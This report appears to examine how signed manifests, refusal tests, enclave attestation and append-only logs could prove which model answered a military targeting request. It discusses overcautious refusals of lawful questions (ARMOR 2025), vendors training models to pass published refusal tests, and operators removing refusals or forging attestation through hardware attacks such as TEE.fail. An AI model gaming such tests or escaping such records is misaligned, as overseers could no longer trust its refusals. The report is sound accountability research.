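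Some refusals come from a safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or replies and may block them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests, but Anthropic's evidence in the California case was that its monitor could not block anything. The setup may have changed between the two accounts, or the blogger's sources may have been wrong. A signed manifest covering the classifier and its settings could show which explanation is right, but a hash of Claude's weights would be the same in either case.

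Compression creates the opposite problem, because it changes the hash even if nobody has altered the model's behaviour on purpose. Engineers fit a model onto a smaller computer by storing each weight less precisely, for example in about four bits instead of sixteen. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that publishers sign the full-size weights while many people run a compressed copy, usually one made by somebody else. An army laptop in the field might well run such a copy. If its hash did not match the vendor's, the army could attribute the difference to compression, and an investigator could not tell from the hash whether someone had also removed refusals.

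The investigator could repeat the compression and check whether it produces the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. None recorded enough about the process for an outsider to repeat it from the record alone, although an outsider could obtain the source weights and other data for 148 of them.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections whose publisher discloses an unusual amount of detail. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the four-bit files, because those details left out a compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model. With both, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the originals bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five matched on another.

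The compiler setting matters because it affects rounding. Some processors multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation, and the tiny difference occasionally changes a weight to a neighbouring value. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined step, a test model compressed on two different machines came out identical, with no measurable loss of quality. Recording the setting in the manifest would remove most of the doubt with almost no effort. Without that record, an edit can be mistaken for a rounding difference. Their statistical test could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, as well as one targeted edit. They did not examine whether changes that small could remove refusals.

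A simpler option would be for whoever compressed the model to sign the result. The signature would identify the person responsible, but a dishonest person could sign an altered file just as easily.

### A fuller manifest

The planning model's manifest should therefore cover everything that shapes a reply: the weights, any adapters, the tokenizer, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the decoding settings and a full recipe for any compression. OpenSSF's format can already cover configuration files, tokenizers and datasets along with the weights, so the signer can choose to include much of this.

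*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also proposes binding signed statements about a model's history to its hash, including the data and code used to make it and the dates of the training run. Before deployment, a checkpoint in the software would examine these statements, then admit the model, hold it for review or block it, and record each decision. For October's planning model, an investigator would find an entry showing what evidence was available when the checkpoint admitted it. The proposal is still a design, and its developers have planned an evaluation but not reported one.

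American purchasing rules already mention several of these parts. Under a White House memorandum from December 2025, written to keep ideological bias out of language models, a company selling another developer's model may have to disclose its own "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates to apply the memorandum, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memorandum encourages agencies to follow it for national security systems but does not require them to. A written description given to a contracting officer is also weaker evidence than a signed hash, because nobody can check it against the files in use.

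An army could reasonably object that a public manifest would help an enemy work out how to mislead its model. It could instead publish only the manifest's hash and show the contents to an investigator later. To reveal some entries and keep others secret, it would publish a separate hash for each one. Short entries would then need extra protection, because an outsider could hash every likely decoding setting until one matched the published hash. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then disclosing the number along with the entry.

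### Testing every signed version

Even a complete manifest identifies a model but does not describe its behaviour. To find out whether October's model refuses less, someone has to give both versions the same requests.

A vendor, or preferably an outside tester, could run a fixed set of unlawful orders on every version of a model and publish the results beside that version's hash. The signed record would also need the hash of the test set and the rule for scoring replies, so that nobody could quietly make the test easier. If September's model refused 310 of 322 unlawful orders and October's refused 240, people who had never seen the contract could see the drop. The tools for this are partly in place. Tan and colleagues include a summary of test results among the statements they would bind to a model's hash, and Google wants to extend model signing to evaluation results.

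Mavi and colleagues wrote one possible test set, 322 short requests that break the 161 rules of customary humanitarian law catalogued by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One request is for ways to disguise combatants as civilians. They sent each request once, with no follow-up, and three other language models voted on whether the reply was a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 88.82 per cent for Mistral Large, which answered 36 requests, to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small differences mean little, since GPT-4o's 98.76 per cent and o3-mini's 99.07 per cent are one request apart.

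The models differed much more in how often they explained their refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused with an explanation on 80.12 per cent of the requests, and o3-mini on only 7.76 per cent. This matters for a record of refusals because an investigator couldn't learn from a bare apology why the model declined, but might find the painted yard mentioned in an explanation.

These requests were openly unlawful, and the models date from late 2024 and early 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) treats the results as encouraging but calls the models' ability to refuse "brittle". Mavi and colleagues also found weaknesses when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. The invented planner's request is harder still, because it names a barracks and nothing in its wording is unlawful. A test set for planning models would need orders like this, in which the only sign of a problem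 is an old date or a detail in an attached image.

*ARMOR 2025* measures the opposite fault, refusing when there is a lawful answer. Its 519 multiple-choice questions come from American military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and official ethics. One question is about the limits on an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. Across 21 models, average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

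*ARMOR 2025* counts every refusal as a failure, along with any reply that does not match one of the three options, so some "refusals" may only be badly formatted answers. Filters reacting to words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" seem to have caused several real refusals. The Pentagon could reasonably want to remove refusals like these.

The two tests would be more useful together, because a model could get a perfect score on Mavi and colleagues' test by refusing everything, which would earn it zero on *ARMOR 2025*. A model that refused nothing could still do well on *ARMOR 2025* while helping with every war crime on Mavi and colleagues' list. A better contract clause would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum for unlawful ones, and would name the test for each. *WARBENCH* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single refusal rate. Across its 136 military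 scenarios, how readily newer models refused bore little relation to how well their answers followed the law when they did engage. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 8.1 per cent of the time, but a buyer could not judge from that figure alone whether its other answers were lawful.

If the test orders are published, a vendor could train a model to refuse exactly those orders and comply with similar ones. The tester could guard against this by keeping some of the orders secret and publishing only their hash until after the test. Tests can also miss behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

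Vendors may also prefer not to publish their models' refusal scores. Now that the appeals court in Washington has upheld Anthropic's exclusion, a vendor could lose a contract by publishing a high score beside its model's hash. Requiring every supplier to publish would at least stop the more open ones from being at a disadvantage.

### Keeping retired models

Even if nobody tested the September model while it was in service, investigators could test it later and give it the disputed order again, provided its weights survive. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Gov fits neither description neatly, since Anthropic supplied it only to national security customers. The commitment also doesn't give investigators a right to use the stored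 weights. For military models, a contract could require the vendor or a third party to keep every version that entered service, together with its full manifest. Storage would cost little compared with training, though each extra copy would need protection against theft.

To rerun the order, an investigator would need the exact request, the images and files that came with it, and every part listed in the manifest. Even then the reply may differ, because the software usually picks words partly at random. It can record the starting number for its random choices and reuse it, but rounding can still cause differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can give 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. A busy server may process several requests together and add numbers in a different order than it would for a single request. If two possible next words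 have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

Repeating the order many times gives better evidence than a single rerun. If the September model refused in 190 of 200 runs, a recorded refusal from that month would be plausible. If it never refused in 200 runs, its true refusal rate would very probably be below 1.5 per cent, and the investigator should ask whether somebody forged the record or left out part of the input. Neither result would prove what the model answered at 2:10 on the night in question, but either could support or undermine a stored reply.

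### How long a signature lasts

An inquiry into a strike may begin long after the vendor signed the model. Customary law sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so the signature may have to remain convincing, and therefore impractical to forge, for decades.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or any other algorithm used to sign models. If they do, someone with the method might eventually forge a vendor's signature on a fabricated manifest. Genuine signatures would also become weaker evidence, because the planner's superiors could claim that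 an inconvenient one was forged.

The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST published the first of these in 2024, including two for signatures. Both companies now plan to finish their own move to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The new signatures are longer, at about 3,300 bytes for one common version compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature, but the difference is negligible for a model of hundreds of gigabytes.

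Signing new models with a stronger algorithm does not protect the old records. To protect September's manifest, its keeper would bundle it with the original signature and certificate and send a hash of the bundle to an independent timestamping service. The service would add the date and sign the result with a post-quantum algorithm. This new signature would show that the original existed on that date, even if signatures like the original later became easy to forge. The vendor would not have to take part, so this would work even if it had gone out of business or regretted signing.

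The keeper has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a new timestamp on a forgery proves only that the forgery existed by then. The two companies have not said what they found or how close it comes to a practical attack, so keepers of important records would be wise to start now. Copies of the September hash that several independent parties already hold would also help, because breaking a signature algorithm does not normally break the hash function. If the hash function weakened, someone would have to compute new hashes from the original files while the old ones were still reliable, and a vendor that had deleted its retired weights could not do so.

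## Secure enclaves that report which model is running

Remote attestation from an enclave, the part of a processor meant to keep the machine's operator out, can help show which model a server is running, which a signed manifest does not show. Phones use enclaves to guard fingerprint data and secret keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave. Microsoft publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt it has approved.

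### How remote attestation works

To help a remote inspector check what an army's planning server is running, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software package as it loads it into the enclave. A model's weights are usually too large to include in the package, so software inside the enclave loads and hashes them afterwards.

The inspector sends the server a challenge, a long random number that has not been used before. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and any data the enclave's software adds. Because the challenge is new, the operator cannot answer with an old report from when the server was running the approved model.

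The inspector also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip, not a program imitating one. The chip maker vouches for the key by signing a certificate for it, often through an intermediate certificate, and anyone can check the chain with the maker's public key. For enclaves on Amazon's cloud, Amazon does this. Anyone who relies on the report must therefore trust the chip maker, or Amazon, with its signing key.

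Finally, the inspector compares the measurement with an expected value. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that a match proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. To check that, somebody must have read the source code and be able to build an identical package from it. Their enclave software, which relays requests to language models, has only 851 lines in its trusted part. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one AI coding tool found eight and another found all ten. Military planning software would be much longer, and an outside auditor would need permission to read it.

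### Tying a reply to a model

A report made at start-up contains nothing about any particular reply. To cover a reply, the software in the enclave hashes the request and the answer and puts both hashes into a new report:

σ = Sign_k(m, n, H(M), H(x), H(y))

Here σ is the signature an investigator later checks, and Sign_k means signing with the chip's private key, k. The measurement is m, the challenge is n, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The model is M, the reply is y, and the complete input is x, which includes any instructions and images that accompany the planner's words.

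The chip signs whatever hashes the software passes to it, without checking M, x or y. The hashes are credible only because m identifies that software, which lets an auditor read the code and confirm that it hashes the model it actually runs and the reply it produces.

If someone later changes "declined" to "recommended" in the stored reply, its hash no longer matches H(y). To get a valid signature on the altered text, the operator would have to run different software, which would change m. The army can also give σ and the hashes to an outside body without revealing the target file, as long as it adds a random number to any entry short enough to guess.

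An agency could also mislead an investigator by quietly removing part of a grant application before the model reads it, so Bicakci's design records hashes of both the original document and the cleaned-up text that the model received. If the planning software did the same, an investigator with the original target file could repeat the clean-up and see whether it removed the recent images.

### Linking a reply to a safety test

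*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) adds a model's safety test results to the binding. It addresses the case where a vendor will not hand over its weights and an auditor will not reveal the test questions. Both send their material, encrypted, into an enclave whose code each can check. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A tester could therefore check whether a model refuses unlawful orders without showing those orders to the vendor.

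Later, a user sends a prompt to the model in a new enclave. The software checks that the model's hash matches the one from the test, and stops if it does not. It then returns the response with a signed report that binds the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the test score. An investigator could learn from a single report what the planning model answered and how many unlawful test orders it had refused.

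Compression often prevented Liu and Tsai from matching a running model to a signed one. An optional step addresses this by having the enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the hash of the full version to the hash of the compressed version, so nobody has to reproduce the compression to trust the link.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip. At that speed, a refusal of 300 tokens takes nearly three minutes. That is too slow for a staff working through hundreds of targets, though the invented planner had an hour and could wait.

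The paper puts the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but its price table gives that ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the increase comes mainly from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

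They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a report to prove in court after an accident that the car was running a properly tested model. That operator would want to keep the report, but an army that overrode a refusal might want to get rid of it. The enclave would not keep a copy, because each session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage.

### Proving that a safety check ran

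Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, aim to prove only that a named safety check ran before a user received an answer. The check, which they call a guardrail, is a program that examines requests, actions or replies and may block them. A developer loads a public guardrail into an enclave, along with code that passes everything through the guardrail, and then adds a private AI agent. The signed report contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the request and response. This lets the user confirm, without seeing the agent's instructions, that the check ran.

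They tested the design on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 to write the answers. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion weights, and the other was a fact-checking program. The enclave made the system 34 per cent slower on average, and producing each report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for a small machine that could run the agent without an enclave. In 210 trials, the team altered a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report or the response, and verification detected the change every time.

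However, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on other companies' servers. The enclave could prove which service it had called and how, but not which weights had answered, so an investigator could not use its report to tell September's planning model from October's. The report would be more useful if somebody later claimed that the army had switched off a law-of-war check, because it would show that the check had run.

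A guardrail can also run and still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in the test. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until something harmful gets through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

### Larger models and smaller machines

Large models need graphics chips, and an enclave in the main processor does not automatically protect computation on them. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip that can produce its own signed report. The two chips set up an encrypted connection before work begins, and the final report covers both. If an operator used an ordinary graphics chip instead, verification would fail because the chip's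 report would be missing.

They tested the system with an uncompressed copy of the same eight-billion-weight Llama model. A run that proved single replies took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, mostly because the software had to hash about 15 gigabytes of weights. In a session of 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds because the software hashed the model only once. The proofs would therefore add little delay to each reply from a planning model that stays loaded all night. The prototype assumes that the weights fit in the memory of one graphics chip, but those of the largest commercial models do not.

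The same system can produce reports about retraining and compression. Compressing the Llama model took about 13 minutes, and proving it added less than 40 seconds. Investigators can also link these reports. If the army required a report for every retraining, they could trace an October reply back to the September model and to a hash of the data used to retrain it. With access to the data, they could see whether it consisted of corrected map references or of examples of the model complying with orders it used to refuse.

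Drones, ground sensors and other small platforms often have much weaker processors. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) used a development board with 256 kilobytes of memory and an image classifier of 76 kilobytes. Classifying an image took 1.16 seconds, including 0.83 milliseconds for their protection, and signing a proof took another 230 milliseconds. The protected code both reads the camera and runs the classifier, so malware elsewhere on the device cannot substitute another picture. They did not test a drone, but a small one could carry a chip like this. A classifier this small could not explain a refusal, but the device could prove that the classifier had labelled a building as a school.

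Each proof in the published design also contains a number that must rise with every use. The number can skip ahead, and the caller can choose not to request a proof, so a gap in the numbers does not necessarily mean that someone removed a proof. An investigator could use gaps to spot missing proofs if the number had to rise by exactly one and every use produced a proof.

### What an attested refusal would show

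Suppose the planning model ran in an enclave at 2:10 and an outside body received the signed report that night. A year later, if nobody had compromised the hardware, the investigator could show that the approved software loaded September's model, received this request with these images and produced this refusal. The planner could not credibly claim that another model had written the refusal or that somebody had invented it after the strike.

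The time of the refusal is harder to prove, because the operator may control the server's clock and the investigator was not there to send a challenge. Instead, an outside body could publish a new random number every minute, and the enclave's software would use it as the challenge. A report containing the number for 2:10 cannot have been made before 2:10, and if the outside body received it at 2:11, it was made by then.

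The report would not cover a second model outside the enclave. If at 2:30 the planner copied the request to a laptop running another company's model, the laptop would produce no report, and the 2:10 report would still be valid and accurate.

The planner could also send the request to the attested model 20 times and keep only the reply that recommends the building. The report on that reply would be genuine, and it would mislead an investigator more than an unsigned printout would. To find the other 19 attempts, the investigator would need a list of every report, kept where the planner could not edit it.

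Bicakci says attestation certifies that the right model processed the unmodified input, not that the model "made a good decision".

### Attacks on enclave hardware

The scheme fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key or makes the hardware sign false information. In 2025 and 2026 several research teams did so on widely used server chips.

WireTap, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced in 2025, broke the attestation of SGX, an older Intel enclave technology. The attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with these keys can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection, they told The Hacker News (2025).

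Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, worked on both Intel and AMD servers using a device that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham, says it needs only limited access to the motherboard and can leave no trace. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the attack falsified attestation on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines.

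Intel linked both attacks to servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. The WireTap team then extended its work to newer DDR5 servers, including those with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the equipment they used for under $1,000. They extracted a key from an Intel server that the attestation system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report. They also ran AI software with no protection while presenting the report of an NVIDIA graphics chip in another computer as their own.

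This result affects the combination of Intel and NVIDIA technology that Chantasantitam and colleagues used, though they had explicitly excluded physical attacks. An operator with such a key could run October's model and produce a report that appears valid but names September's.

Two attacks from 2026 did not require physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets whoever runs an AMD server read and change supposedly protected memory. It can also forge attestation reports, so that altered software passes as the approved version. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the report-signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors,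 the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD issued patches for Fabricked covering three generations of processors. It had also issued updates for StackWarp, another SEV-SNP flaw reported in January (The Hacker News, 2026). But neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes for TEE.fail, a physical attack, according to SC Media. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Red Hot Cyber reported that Arm, another chip designer, also said its guarantees do not cover physical access.

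Intel recommends countering attacks like Battering RAM with a stronger memory-protection setting available on newer Xeon processors. TEE.fail is harder to fix on existing machines because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that no update could change how current processors encrypt memory. The researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

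### When the operator is the suspect

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for an ordinary cloud service, because the customer relies on the cloud company to guard its buildings and the company would lose business if its staff tampered with the servers. In a military data centre, the organisation guarding the building may be the one that wants to erase the record of a refusal. It can open the server at any time, and an army with its own electronics laboratories can easily obtain the $1,000 of equipment needed.

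A planner with only an hour is unlikely to attack a processor. The work takes specialists and probably somebody's approval, so more people could later talk about it. But the operator could do it long before the disputed order, and might need to only once. Someone with the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted could sign forged reports on any processor.

An operator who can forge new reports still cannot withdraw a genuine one that an outside body received at 2:11. The operator is also unlikely to have forged a refusal that embarrasses it. An attested refusal can therefore remain fairly strong evidence against the operator, even if it came from hardware the operator could have broken. The main exception is a refusal forged by an insider who wants to discredit a superior and has access to both the server and the outside body's submission channel. The investigator should be much more suspicious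 of an attested recommendation that the army produces a year later.

AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and announced it in April 2026, so an investigator cannot fully trust an AMD attestation report made before the server was patched. Reports normally include the firmware version, which should help investigators tell reliable reports from doubtful ones. On Milan processors, however, the attack published in May undermines this check, because a compromised chip can pass as updated.

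### Making tampering harder

Banks keep important keys in sealed modules that erase the keys if somebody opens the case. An army could put its planning server in a similar enclosure, with sensors that wipe the attestation key if anybody drills into it or lifts the lid. This is difficult for a large AI server, which gives off a lot of heat and needs occasional repairs. Moving only the signing key into a small sealed module would be easier, but the module would sign whatever the exposed server sent it.

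Physical inspection could address the same problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, some services that rely on enclaves have started checking that a server is in a secure cloud facility. Some are also working on accepting reports only from listed processors known to be in secure places. Intel says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. For the planning server, an outside inspector could list its chips, seal the cabinet and return at intervals to check the seal. A key stolen from any other machine would then be useless. But the army would have to let the inspector into a targeting centre, and proof that the server is in a secure cloud facility would mean little if the company running the facility works for the army.

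Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which report to trust. If an investigator required all the reports to agree, a forger would have to break every type of chip. But the same attack can affect more than one maker's chips, as Battering RAM and TEE.fail both did with Intel and AMD. Using several enclaves also weakens secrecy, because each would hold the weights and the target file, and breaking any one of them could leak both. Small rounding differences might also make the same model word its replies differently on two machines, so the investigator would have to compare the decisions in the replies, not the hashes.

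### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret parts. The vendor would first publish a commitment to the model's weights, a value that works much like a hash. When the army ran the model, its computer would translate every step of the calculation into a large system of equations. It would then prove that it has weights matching the commitment and that, with those weights, the equations lead from the request to the reply.

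An investigator could check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. If the army had used different weights or altered the reply, it would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof. Opening the server would not help the army forge one, because the proof does not depend on a secret key stored there.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In April 2026 Bicakci called it "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights, and he expects the method to become practical only in the medium to long term. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues give a figure of about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network far smaller than today's large language models. This is only a rough guide to the time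 needed to prove a refusal, because a training step takes more computation than a single run of the same network. But a language model runs once for each token, so a 300-token refusal would require proving about 300 runs of a much larger model.

The army would not need the proof at 2:10. A computer could produce it later, during an inquiry, if somebody had kept the weights, the request and the random starting number. Weeks of work might be acceptable for one disputed strike. The army would have to cooperate, unless the vendor or a third party also held the material. Even with all the material, the proof would not show that anyone sent the request that night, and neither would rerunning a stored model.

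## Certificate Transparency and how an append-only log is enforced

A planner who asks a model the same question 20 times and keeps only the most convenient reply can mislead an investigator, unless every reply goes into a log that the planner cannot edit. Website security already depends on such a system, Certificate Transparency, which keeps public append-only logs of the certificates that authenticate websites. Browsers enforce it by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging.

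### The DigiNotar break-in

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and browsers trust several hundred authorities, any of which can vouch for any site. In summer 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. With a certificate for google.com, attackers could pose as Google and read what people sent to it. They appear to have compromised some 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran.

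The Google engineer Ben Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least 19 July, but the fraudulent google.com certificate was discovered only on 28 August. The full number of fraudulent certificates may never be known, because DigiNotar did not have records of them all. DigiNotar lost its trusted status two weeks after the discovery and was bankrupt by 20 September. A certificate that the Dutch government relied on also lost its trusted status, so for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market.

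In November 2011, Laurie and Langley proposed publishing every certificate in a log that anyone could check (*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*). They wanted to make it very difficult for an authority to issue a certificate without the website's owner knowing.

### What the logs exposed at Symantec

The logs soon exposed improper certificates from a much larger company. In 2015 Symantec, an American security firm, admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, including Google. Google's engineers then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work", as Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec checked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

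In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. Symantec's account, *Issue T*, traced 127 of them to its partner CrossCert. By March Google put the number of certificates Symantec had wrongly issued at 30,000. The Hacker News (2017) reported that Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out when every major authority had made such mistakes.

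Google went ahead, and Symantec sold its certificate business that year. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it also stopped trusting those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest and which predated compulsory logging. It stopped trusting the rest in October.

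### How a Merkle tree works

To prove that an old entry belongs to a simple hash chain, the log's keeper must supply data from every later entry. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree, which makes the proof much shorter.

Suppose an army's log has eight entries, and entry five is the planning model's refusal to list the building. The log's software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

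h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

H(h1, h2) is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together. The keeper signs the root along with the time and the number of entries. The current specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), puts different bytes in front of entries and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

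An investigator who has the refusal and the signed root can hash the refusal to get h5. The keeper then needs to supply only the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The investigator combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result. If the final hash equals the signed root, the refusal is in the log, because finding false hashes that lead to the same root is practically impossible. The keeper does not have to reveal any other entry, which matters when those entries concern other targets.

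Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose an outsider saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. When the log has eight, the keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider combines the first two to recompute the old root and uses all three to compute the new one. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

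If the keeper deletes entry five, the later entries each move up one place. The four-character roots in this table are invented.

| Part of the tree | Eight entries | After deleting entry five |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | H(h12, h34) | H(h12, h34) |
| Right half | H(H(h5, h6), H(h7, h8)) | H(H(h6, h7), h8) |
| Root | 4be1 | c907 |

The left half stays the same, but the right half and the root change. Anyone who saved the six-entry root can demand a consistency proof, which the keeper will be unable to produce. As with a simple chain, this check works only if somebody outside saved a root.

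### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest keeper can also present a split view, showing different versions of the log to different readers. In the army's case, the keeper shows the planning software a version that contains the refusal, because the software checks for it, and shows an inspector a version without that entry, entry five. The keeper only appends to each version, so each reader's consistency proofs succeed.

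The two readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove the deception, because the keeper signed both. Laurie suggested that browsers and websites could exchange a few roots whenever they connect, a technique called gossip. He also argued that nobody would need to trust a log, because anyone could check it. The 2021 specification he co-wrote is more cautious, describing gossip as a subject of research and saying that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until something prevents split views.

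Witnesses do this comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose the army's log has five witnesses and readers accept only roots with three countersignatures. Two conflicting versions would need six countersignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do.

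Witnesses see only hashes, so they don't need permission to read target files. They could learn how busy the planners were from the number of entries, but the log's operator could hide this by adding dummy entries to keep the total rate steady.

Laurie and colleagues note that logs do not detect bad certificates and rely on interested parties, such as website owners, to look for them. Google, for example, had an obvious reason to search for false google.com certificates. The people with the strongest interest in a strike log are those living near the targets, but no army will let them read it, so an inspector with clearance would have to read it for them.

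### Why certificate authorities comply

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Chrome requires logging for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Apple began requiring logging that October, for both its browser and apps on its devices. Hardenize (2021), a web security company, observed that Chrome's market share made logging effectively compulsory for all websites.

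Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, an authority may issue an unlogged certificate, but the certificate fails when a browser checks it, so customers have no use for it. Chrome currently requires receipts from at least two logs, or three for certificates that last more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two different operators. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt more than one log to hide a certificate.

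Until April 2022, Google required one of the receipts to come from a log it ran itself (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). By then, Chrome had been checking for a year whether logs published the certificates they had issued receipts for (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

The arrangement works largely because browser makers can reject certificates without asking the certificate authorities. This gives browser makers a lot of power, which is what Symantec complained about.

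### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies a similar rule to Private Cloud Compute, an AI service announced in 2024 that answers requests needing a larger model than an iPhone can run. Before sending a request, the phone checks each server's attestation report and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public append-only log. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, also from Apple, describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency and inspect each release. Apple could write a version that copied people's requests, but phones would not send requests to it until it was in the log.

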